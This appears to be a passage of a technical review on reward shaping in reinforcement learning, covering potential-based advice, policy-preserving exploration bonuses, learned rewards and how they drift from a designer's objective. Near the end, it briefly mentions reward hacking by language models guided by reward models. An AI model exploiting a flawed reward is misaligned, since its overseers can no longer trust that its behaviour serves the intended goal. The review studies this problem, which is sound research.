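Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed an early method of this kind, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Its potential depends on the action as well as the state. The agent learns this potential alongside its Q-values, with the same kind of update, but uses the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. If f(s, a) is the advice for taking action a in state s, each update moves Φ(s, a) towards

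−f(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

The agent trains on the designer's reward plus a difference of potentials, γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). Once Φ has converged, this difference equals the original advice f(s, a) on average.

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the optimal policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this is wrong. When the shaping rewards cancel along a run, they leave behind the current potential of the state and action where the run starts:

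shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

The original proof used the initial potential Φ₀ in place of Φₜ, which is correct only for the first action. With an ordinary potential, the remaining term is the same for every action in a state, but here it differs between actions and can change their ranking.

Suppose the advice in the two-state task gives 20 for going left. Φ(S, left) settles at −20 and the other potentials at 0. Going left is then worth 1 + 20 = 21 and going right is still worth 9, so the agent goes left, as it would if the designer had added the advice directly.

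Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a 2 × 2 grid where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and the advice gave 1 for moving away from the goal. Agents using DPBA did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, which does speed up learning. The error also explains why DPBA did not protect Hu and colleagues' CartPole agents from a harmful reward. Bahrpeyma therefore reclassifies DPBA from having an exact guarantee to having no established guarantee.

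Adding Φₜ back when choosing an action fixes the problem. In the example, going left then scores 21 − 20 = 1, while going right scores 9. The corrected agents found the optimal policy on the 2 × 2 grid despite the bad advice, but with good advice they learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

The first update shows why. Suppose all values start at 0, the advice gives 1 for a good move, and the learning rate for Φ is 0.1. When the agent first makes this move, the shaping reward is 0 because all the potentials are 0. The move's Q-value stays at 0 while Φ falls to −0.1, so their sum is −0.1 and the advised move looks worse than the untried ones. This continues while Φ is falling, because the agent adds the latest potential to Q-values it learned with earlier, less negative potentials.

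Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the designer's reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent ignores the advice and can converge to the optimal policy like a learner without advice. In the experiments, PIES overcame the bad advice on the 2 × 2 grid and sped up learning with good advice on a 20 × 20 grid and in CartPole.

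Behboudian and colleagues chose C based on the quality of the advice. On the 2 × 2 grid, they phased out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way.

### Taking the bonus back

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for making exploration bonuses policy-preserving. These bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so they depend on what it has already seen. They are often called intrinsic motivation, but no outer loop trains them on the designer's return. Under potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent receives each bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts them all. Because later rewards count for less, the program first divides each bonus by γ once for every step since the agent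 received it.

Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9 and the first action earns a bonus of 1. At the third step, PBIM subtracts 1/γ² ≈ 1.23. Discounted to the first step, this amount is 0.9² × 1.23 ≈ 1, so it cancels the bonus.

The same paper introduces generalized reward matching (GRM), which cancels each bonus with a later deduction from the agent's reward and lets the designer choose when that deduction happens. The version tested makes the deduction D steps after the bonus, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

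| Step | Original bonus | PBIM | GRM with D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.11 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.23 | 0 |
| Discounted total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At step 2, the agent already has the bonus and faces a deduction worth 1.11 whatever it does next, so the deduction does not affect which action is best. Ending the episode early would not avoid the deduction, because PBIM would then subtract 1.11 at step 2.

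PBIM and GRM are both forms of potential-based shaping. Any sequence of bonuses is a difference of potentials if the potential at each step is minus the discounted sum of the bonuses still to come. But the starting potential then depends on what the agent will do, so the bonuses can change which policy is optimal. Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ proposed, does not fix this, so PBIM sets it to a value that cancels the starting potential. The program can do this using only the bonuses, without calculating the other potentials. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM can express every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policy.

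The conversion is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if episodes end and the bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet the second condition. Empowerment does not, because a state's empowerment depends partly on what the agent's future actions could achieve there.

The repayment depends on the episode's history, and Bahrpeyma points out that a guarantee for a history-dependent potential has to be stated over histories. An agent that sees only the current state may not benefit from that guarantee.

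For example, suppose actions A and B both lead from the start to the same state X, where the agent takes one last step. A gives a bonus of 1, and B gives a designer's reward of 0.5. PBIM subtracts 1.11 at X if the agent chose A, so B is the better choice. But a Q-learner has only one set of values for X, whichever action it took to get there, so the subtraction lowers its estimates for A and B equally. Its estimate for A remains 0.5 higher, and the agent keeps choosing A.

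GRM with D = 1 has the same problem in this example. It avoids the problem when the bonus depends only on the state the agent enters, because the amount subtracted on the next step then depends only on that state. In that case, the method is ordinary shaping with potential F/γ, where F is the bonus for entering the state.

### Stalling for bonuses in gridworlds

Forbes and colleagues tested the conversions in DoorKey, an 8 × 8 gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and episodes lasted up to 640 steps. The agent also received a bonus of α/n, where n was the number of visits it had made to its current cell in that episode, with separate counts for before and after it picked up the key.

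This bonus can make stalling worthwhile. With γ = 0.995, delaying the goal by one step lowers the return by at most 0.005, while staying one more step in a newly entered cell earns 0.0125 with α = 0.025.

The agents used PPO with memory and trained for 10 million steps. The table gives their average steps per episode after training with γ = 0.995. The normalised versions subtract the average bonus at each step before calculating the repayment.

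| Added reward | α = 0.02 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Uncorrected bonus | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| PBIM, normalised | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | Did not learn | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Agents trained with the uncorrected bonus learned to reach the goal but took over 20 steps longer than the best agents. GRM with D = 10 removed most of this delay and sped up learning. In an easier setting with γ = 0.99 and a smaller bonus, all eight kinds of agent learned and took about 36 or 37 steps. Forbes and colleagues report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across separate training runs, so we can't tell how much the results depended on chance.

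PBIM without normalisation failed in both settings even though it preserves the optimal policy. Forbes and colleagues attribute the failure to the last step, where PBIM subtracts the bonuses given earlier. Because exploration bonuses are always positive, this subtraction is a large penalty, and the agent can learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. Normalisation brings the expected subtraction close to zero, but the normalised agents still took over 50 steps.

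If the agent repays a bonus immediately, it soon learns that the bonus is worth nothing and may stop exploring. Delaying the repayment lets the bonus guide the agent for longer, but also mislead it for longer. The conversion relies on the agent being slow to learn the full consequences of its actions, because an agent that knew them from the start would get no guidance from a bonus it had to repay in full.

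In a second test, a tabular Q-learner had to walk past a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Its bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which trains one neural network to predict the output of a second network whose random weights stay fixed. RND uses the prediction error as the bonus because predictions tend to be worse in unfamiliar states.

The task was easy enough that exploration bonuses could only hinder learning. Without a bonus, the agent found the shortest route in about 500 episodes. With the uncorrected bonus, it took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards and still settled on a suboptimal policy. Over ten runs, only agents with no bonus and those using GRM with D = 1 consistently took the shortest route after training. PBIM and GRM with D = 10 were less reliable. This fits the argument about histories, because an RND bonus depends on the state the agent enters, so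 with D = 1 the later deduction that cancels the bonus depends on a state the Q-learner can see.

### Long episodes and corrections that depend on the action

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents rarely score consistently without an exploration bonus. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that the earlier conversions removed the benefit of that bonus in this game.

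PBIM failed because episodes could last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of an episode that long leads to a repayment of about 4 × 10¹⁹ on the last. In the gridworlds, which had at most 640 steps, the repayment would be about 600. The huge penalties quickly made the agent settle on standing still, and it never scored. Forbes and colleagues ran each version of PBIM only once, but they observed rewards of the predicted size, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

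For GRM, they tried a range of delays and found that short ones worked best. Even with D = 1, agents scored significantly lower (ten runs) than agents with the uncorrected RND bonus (20 runs). They also adapted PIES to shrink the bonus to zero by the middle of training. These agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

The 2025 paper's own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions look worthwhile. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the designer's reward (V_E and Q_E) and for the bonus (V_I), all under its current policy. For an action with bonus F that leads to s', the program calculates

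c = V_E + V_I − Q_E − F − γV_I(s'),

which is the policy's combined value minus the action's. It then adds a correction to the bonus:

- min(0, c − ε) if Q_E is less than V_E, where ε is a tiny positive number;
- max(0, c) otherwise.

Adding the bonus to the designer's reward therefore doesn't change whether an action is worse than the policy.

Suppose actions A and B both end the episode. A gives a designer's reward of 2 and no bonus, and B gives a designer's reward of 1 and a bonus of 5. If the agent currently chooses A, its policy has a combined value of 2, while choosing B would give 6. ADOPS cuts B's bonus to just under 1, which lowers B's combined value to just under 2.

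ADOPS can keep rewards that no potential can express. For example, if the added reward equals the designer's reward, every return doubles and the optimal policy stays the same. GRM would subtract the added reward later, so its total would no longer depend on the agent's actions. An ideal version of ADOPS, with access to the optimal values, would not change the added reward.

ADOPS does not require episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on later actions. Its proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the learner settles only on policies that Forbes and colleagues call stable. In the example, always choosing B is unstable. If the agent starts out choosing B, that policy has a combined value of 6, and ADOPS raises A's bonus to 4 so that A's combined value is also 6. The agent then has no reason to switch. If it switches to A anyway, it still receives 6. A becomes strictly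 better only after this switch, when ADOPS lowers B's combined value to 6 − ε.

Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learner would explore enough to leave an unstable policy. But in this example, the incentive to stay with A is only ε, which they set to 10⁻⁷ in their experiments, whereas a potential would preserve the full difference of 1 between the two actions. ADOPS preserves which policy is best but not its margin over the others, so an agent with a nearly optimal shaped return can still be far from the best return under the designer's reward.

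Because value estimates are also poor early in training, a variant called ADOPES starts with the uncorrected bonus and gradually phases in the correction. In 20 runs each, ADOPS, ADOPES and a version of ADOPES with half the bonus all scored significantly higher than PIES, and they also improved on GRM and PBIM.

All three had higher average scores than agents with the uncorrected RND bonus, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). Because they tested three versions, this is modest evidence that the correction improves on the bonus. There is much stronger evidence that the correction avoids the losses caused by the earlier conversions. The version with half the bonus learned fastest, which suggests that the standard RND bonus was too large and that PIES did well early because it shrank the bonus.

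### Training a policy-preserving reward on the designer's return

These methods all take advice or an exploration bonus as given and limit its effect on the optimal policy, but they do not select which reward to add. An outer loop can select the reward based on how it affects the designer's return, but the usual methods for doing so do not limit the reward's effect on the optimal policy.

Bahrpeyma's review, which covers work up to August 2026, classifies methods by what drives their changes to the reward and what guarantee they have. In his sample, no additive method both chooses its signal by measured return and preserves the optimum exactly. He classes LIRPG, Hu and colleagues' learned weights and BARFI as using measured return without a formal guarantee. PBIM and ADOPS have exact guarantees under their assumptions, but their signals come from exploration bonuses. He warns that he chose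 a representative sample instead of searching the literature systematically, so a method that does both may exist outside it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis had already combined the two properties in 2011, when they used PGRD to train a potential on the designer's return. Bahrpeyma lists their 2010 work on PGRD, but as a method that replaces the reward instead of adding to it. When the potential changes, other agents can mix rewards from different versions of it. The 2011 planners avoid this because they recalculate their values at every decision, using one version throughout the search. In the mazes, though, these potentials did worse than the unrestricted reward.

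ROSA was also designed to achieve both properties in an agent that learns a policy, but its shaping terms do not fully cancel with the published settings.

Combining the two properties is harder in a policy-gradient agent. Suppose an outer loop like LIRPG's trained a bonus that PBIM then converted, and the agent learned with REINFORCE from complete returns. Like other potential-based rewards, the converted bonus would leave the average policy update unchanged, so the meta-gradient would be zero on average. The outer loop could still affect the noise in the updates, or exploit errors in value estimates if the agent used them. It has more room to improve a planner that searches only a few steps ahead, because a different potential can change the planner's choices.

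## How learned rewards depart from the designer's objective

A learned reward is meant to differ from the designer's reward, as the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' grid did. It does harm only when it drifts, that is, when it comes to favour behaviour that earns a lower return under the designer's reward than the agent could otherwise obtain.

To detect drift, the designer has to train an agent on the learned reward and measure how much of the designer's reward it collects, because comparing the learned reward function with the designer's doesn't reveal drift. The designer then has to compare that amount with what the same agent collects when trained on another reward, such as the designer's own.

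Bahrpeyma recommends reporting three kinds of safety separately. Objective safety means the added reward preserves the intended optimum. Optimisation stability means learning stays stable while the reward changes. Distributional robustness means the source of the added reward stays accurate in the states the policy reaches as it changes. A potential provides only objective safety, so an agent trained with one can still earn a lower return under the designer's reward.

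### The two-state task after a change

In the two-state task, going left from S gives a reward of 1, and going right leads to M, which gives a reward of 10. The one-step planner went right when given either a potential of 9 at S and 10 at M or a bonus of 2 for going right.

Suppose the designer's reward at M falls from 10 to 0.5 and both signals stay the same. Going right is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the designer, so the agent should go left for a reward of 1. The table compares the one-step planner with a full planner, which looks ahead to the end of the task.

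| Planner | Added reward | Left | Right | Choice | Designer's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Potential | −8 | −8.55 | Left | 1 |
| Full | Bonus | 1 | 2.45 | Right | 0.45 |
| One-step | Potential | −8 | 0 | Right | 0.45 |
| One-step | Bonus | 1 | 2 | Right | 0.45 |
| One-step | None | 1 | 0 | Left | 1 |

With the potential, entering M still gives 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, but leaving it now gives 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, which discounts to −8.55. The full planner counts this loss and goes left again. The bonus has no matching deduction, so the full planner keeps going right and loses 0.55. The one-step planner doesn't look ahead to the loss at M, so both signals mislead it, and it would now do better with neither.

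A Q-learner takes longer to reach the full planner's choices. Suppose it has learned the old values, always takes the highest-valued action and has a learning rate of 0.1. With the potential, it makes 43 more trips to M before it switches to going left, the same number as with no shaping. With the bonus, its value for going right falls from 11 to 2.45 and stays there, so it never switches.

Further outer-loop training can correct the bonus if it includes the designer's new reward and the agent still tries both actions. A full planner that chooses by soft-max with τ = 1 goes right with probability 0.81. The gradient of the designer's return with respect to the bonus is then 0.81 × 0.19 × (−0.55), or about −0.08, so the bonus shrinks. Once it falls below 0.55, the planner goes left more often than right. But with τ = 100, the setting in Sorg and colleagues' mazes, the planner initially goes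 left with a probability of about 10⁻⁶³. The outer loop then has practically no chance of sampling that better action, so the bonus stays.

A potential learned from value estimates is easier to correct in this case, because the agent observes M's new reward of 0.5 on every visit to M, even if it never tries going left. With a learning rate of 0.1, the potential of M falls below 10/9 after 27 visits, and the one-step planner then goes left too.

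In this example the task changed after training, but a learned reward can also depart from the designer's objective because of how the outer loop works. Experiments have measured the harm from evaluating a learned reward over too short a period, and from outer loops that rarely receive the main reward. The claims that reusing a reward or ties between policies also cause such departures rest mainly on argument.

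### An outer loop with too short a window

In PGRD, the factor β sets how much of the record of past choices is kept at each step. In the original two-state task, where M yields 10, the average change in the learned reward for going right is proportional to 10β − 1 if the program clears the record between runs. This reward rises, as it should, when β = 0.9, but falls when β is below 0.1 because the program gives going right too little credit for the 10 collected one step later. If the reward keeps falling, even a full planner eventually goes left and collects 1 instead of 9.

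*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examines the same problem in programs that tune a neural network's learning rate. Tuning can take thousands of outer updates, each requiring an inner training run, so researchers usually make the inner runs much shorter than the training they care about. Wu and colleagues found that short runs favour learning rates that are much too small, an effect they call short-horizon bias.

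They explain it with a noisy quadratic loss. Suppose the loss is ½(x² + 0.01y²), training starts at x = 1 and y = 10, and the gradient for x contains noise with a variance of 1. The average loss depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

| Learning rate | After 10 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

A small learning rate reduces the loss quickly because it damps the noise in x, but it makes slow progress in y, where the slope is gentle. A program that compares rates of 0.1 and 0.5 after 10 steps picks 0.1, although 0.5 is better in the long run. Nearly all the remaining loss at 0.5 comes from noise, so lowering the rate at the end would remove most of it.

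The bias requires both noise and directions that differ in steepness. Without noise, or if every direction has the same steepness and noise, choosing the best learning rate one step at a time is also best in the long run.

In experiments on neural networks, Wu and colleagues ran the outer loop long enough to optimise its short-run objective well, so that any failure would come from the objective itself. With a window of 100 steps, it produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. The tuned schedules did far worse than a fixed rate chosen by hand, and some made training extremely slow.

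These experiments concern learning rates, so they don't show how large the bias is for learned rewards. But LIRPG evaluates an intrinsic reward by the policy after a single update, so it may also favor a reward that brings a quick gain over one that brings a larger gain later.

The most direct evidence about learned rewards comes from Zheng and colleagues, whose agents performed worse in three of four grid worlds when the outer loop maximised episode return instead of lifetime return. The lifetime objective sometimes produced higher episode returns as well. Maximising the return of single episodes can therefore lower it, because an agent that explores early may do better in later episodes.

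Their lifetime value function solves only part of the problem, because the meta-gradient is still truncated after five policy updates. BARFI's implicit gradient would avoid such a short window entirely if the inner loop converged, but 15 policy updates may not be enough for that.

### Reuse with another agent or in another task

A reward that suits one agent can mislead another, as the training reward of −10 at M misled the two-step planner. An outer loop that trained only the one-step planner could not have detected this problem.

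A learned reward can also depend on a regularity in the environment, as the penalty before each swap did in Non-stationary ABC. If an expected swap never came, the penalty would lower the agent's return by 0.18 per episode, based on the earlier figures, with no faster recovery to make up for it. The reward network might stop giving the penalty once its inputs showed that the payoffs had not changed. The reported experiment didn't test this because it kept the regular swap schedule.

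The available measurements give more support for reusing a learned reward with new agents. The reward learned in Random ABC helped agents with different actions and agents that used Q-learning. However, these agents faced the same kind of room and the same ranges of object rewards, and none was a much more capable planner than the agents used in training. The tests show that some changes of agent are harmless, but they do not cover the changes most likely to cause drift.

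Policy invariance makes a fixed potential safer to reuse, though it can still misguide a bounded agent in the new task.

### Selecting rewards in held-out environments

One safeguard is to judge a learned reward in environments where the agent has not trained. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called GERS on four simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The agent trained in one environment with normal physics, and the outer loop scored it in 25 validation environments. These varied two physical properties, such as torso mass and floor friction, from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values.

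The method has five steps:

1. PPO trains a policy on the designer's reward for 30 million steps.
2. A search program proposes 60 reward functions. Each adds a different weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state and action to the designer's reward.
3. A copy of the policy trains on each reward for another 81,920 steps in the original environment.
4. The program measures the designer's return of each copy in the validation environments and shifts its search towards the rewards that did best.
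5. The copy with the highest validation score becomes the starting policy for the next round, for up to 100 rounds.

The outer loop receives only the validation scores, not the states or actions behind them, so it can't compute a meta-gradient through the validation episodes. It uses an evolutionary search called CMA-ES instead.

Usaratniwart and colleagues then tested the final policy in 100 new environments from the same range. They compared it with the PPO policy from the first step and with a policy trained directly in all 26 training and validation environments (domain randomization). The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five runs.

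| Task | PPO in one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than plain PPO on all four tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. With five runs per method, no difference could have met the corrected threshold of 0.00625, because the smallest p-value that a two-sided rank test can give for two groups of five is 2/252, or 0.0079. The results on InvertedPendulum and Hopper reached this minimum, so every GERS run beat every PPO run on those two tasks. The evidence for an improvement there is therefore stronger than the lack of significance suggests.

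It is less clear that the learned rewards caused the improvement. GERS trains up to 6,000 policy copies and repeatedly keeps the one with the best validation score. The same selection with the designer's reward unchanged might also find policies that cope with different physics, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control. GERS can also use about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for PPO and 50 million for domain randomization, although PPO had stopped improving by the end of its training.

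Test returns rose along with validation scores, so the search did not appear to overfit to the 25 validation environments. But the two physical properties varied over the same range in the test and validation environments. In further tests with values up to 4.5 times normal, the policies mostly still worked if only one property was outside that range, but did much worse if both were.

An average validation score can also hide harm in some environments. Suppose the validation set for the two-state task has one version where M gives a reward of 10 and one where it gives 0.5. With the bonus of 2, a full planner averages (9 + 0.45)/2 = 4.73. Without it, the average is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the outer loop rejects the bonus. A one-step planner also averages 4.73 with the bonus but only 1 without it, so the outer loop keeps the bonus even though it lowers the agent's return by 0.55 in the second version.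 To avoid this, a designer has to check the score for each version as well as the average.

### Sparse and noisy returns

A learned reward can drift from the designer's objective if the outer loop rarely receives the rewards that matter most, as happened with the distractor in Devidze's chain experiment. Usaratniwart and colleagues tested only tasks with frequent rewards, so their results don't show whether validation scores would help when important rewards are rare.

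Noise in the scores used to compare rewards causes a different problem. In GERS, the search never settled on one set of weights. Usaratniwart and colleagues attribute this to the short training runs in the inner loop, which left the policies only partly trained, so their scores ranked the rewards wrongly. They inferred this from how the search behaved and did not test it by varying run length. Longer runs could make the ranking more accurate but might also fit the policies more closely to the single training environment.

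Choosing the reward with the highest of many noisy scores also overestimates how good that reward is. If 60 rewards were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the true value. GERS reduces this bias by starting all the copies in a round from the same set of initial positions and drawing new positions for the next round. It also starts each round from the best policy of the previous round instead of the best policy so far, which may have scored well by luck.

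Bahrpeyma also warns that differences between random seeds make outer-loop scores hard to interpret. This noise is more dangerous for an unrestricted reward than for a potential. Where the designer's return barely depends on some part of the reward, noise can push that part in any direction, and the change may matter later for another agent or task. Noise can also change a potential and slow learning, but the optimal policy stays the same as long as the program pairs the potential's values correctly. Using a replay buffer can prevent the program from pairing them correctly.

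### Policies that tie under the learned reward

Policies that are equally optimal for a learned reward can differ in the designer's return. Suppose that in the original two-state task, the training reward for going right is −8 and the other training rewards match the designer's. Going right then has a training return of −8 + 9 = 1, the same as going left. A full planner could therefore choose either, but the designer's return is 9 for right and 1 for left.

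The outer loop is supposed to score this reward by the designer's return of its optimal policy, but the reward has more than one optimal policy. A candidate reward therefore has no definite score, and the optimal reward problem is not well posed. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) fix this in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* by adding a selection rule. The outer loop scores the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one that chooses most randomly, among those that are optimal for the learned reward. Each state's entropy is weighted by how often the agent visits it.

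There is provably exactly one such policy if training can start in any state and every policy keeps visiting all the states. The two-state example doesn't meet the second condition because it ends, but the rule would choose each action half the time there and give the reward a score of 5.

The rule also suggests a way to find that policy. If the agent receives an extra reward for randomness with weight τ, it has a single best policy for every τ above zero. As τ shrinks to zero, this policy approaches the one the rule selects. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm therefore reduces τ gradually while updating the learned reward, the policy and the value estimates together.

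Many earlier methods keep τ fixed, which is easier but solves a slightly different problem. In experiments with a gridworld and a small language model that wrote cheerful tweets, Zeng and colleagues found that a fixed τ generally gave worse solutions to the original problem. However, their guarantee for solving the original problem is much weaker. Increasing the accuracy tenfold multiplies their bound on the number of samples by 10 billion, compared with 1,000 when τ is fixed. Even then, the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best reward.

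A later agent may not follow the policy that the selection rule picks for the outer loop to score. For example, a planner that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list might always go left and collect 1 instead of the expected 5. Zeng and colleagues tested how well their algorithm solves the two-level problem but did not measure how often ties lower the return of new agents, so this cause of drift remains theoretical.

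It cannot arise with exact potential-based shaping, because policies that tie as optimal under the shaped reward also tie under the designer's.

### When the designer's reward is wrong

Both approaches treat the designer's reward as correct. Suppose the reward of 10 at M comes from a faulty sensor, and the true value of reaching M is 0.5. A potential preserves the optimal policy for the recorded reward, which is to go right. An outer loop strengthens any bonus that makes the agent go right, because going right raises the recorded return. More training, a longer window or more validation environments would not reveal the error if the reward still came from the same sensor.

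The problem is hard to avoid when the designer's objective is learned. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a language model guided by a reward model, which predicts how much a user will value each answer. The language model is also penalised for moving away from its original behaviour, which keeps its answers fluent but preserves its biases. Wang and colleagues ask which reward would make the penalised model most useful to the user, a form of the optimal reward problem.

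In one example, the original model gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, respectively. If training uses those values as rewards, the probability of the neutral answer rises to 0.23 and the user's average value is 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the probability to 0.69 and the average to 1.69. These exaggerated rewards differ from the user's values but produce a better result for the user, because they offset the penalty for departing from the original model.

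Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best choice gives the maximum to every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting model delivers, which is 1.69 in the example with a maximum of 3. In their experiments, GPT-4 judged the resulting answers at least as good as those of the competing methods in more than 66% of comparisons on average.

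The calculation assumes that the reward model correctly identifies which answer the user prefers. If the preference were actually reversed, so that the slanted answer was worth 2 and the neutral one 1, the original model's answers would have an average value of 1.9. Using the mistaken values directly would lower this to 1.77, and using the exaggerated rewards would lower it to 1.31. An outer loop that works well can therefore increase the harm caused by an error in its objective.

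The maximum reward limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour, and Wang and colleagues report that it reduces reward hacking. It also limits the damage from a mistaken reward model, but it can't correct the mistake. When learned rewards replace the task reward, Bahrpeyma recommends checking them against a standard not used in training, such as separate human judgements. When they are added to a task reward, he uses the task reward as the standard, which would not expose the faulty sensor at M.
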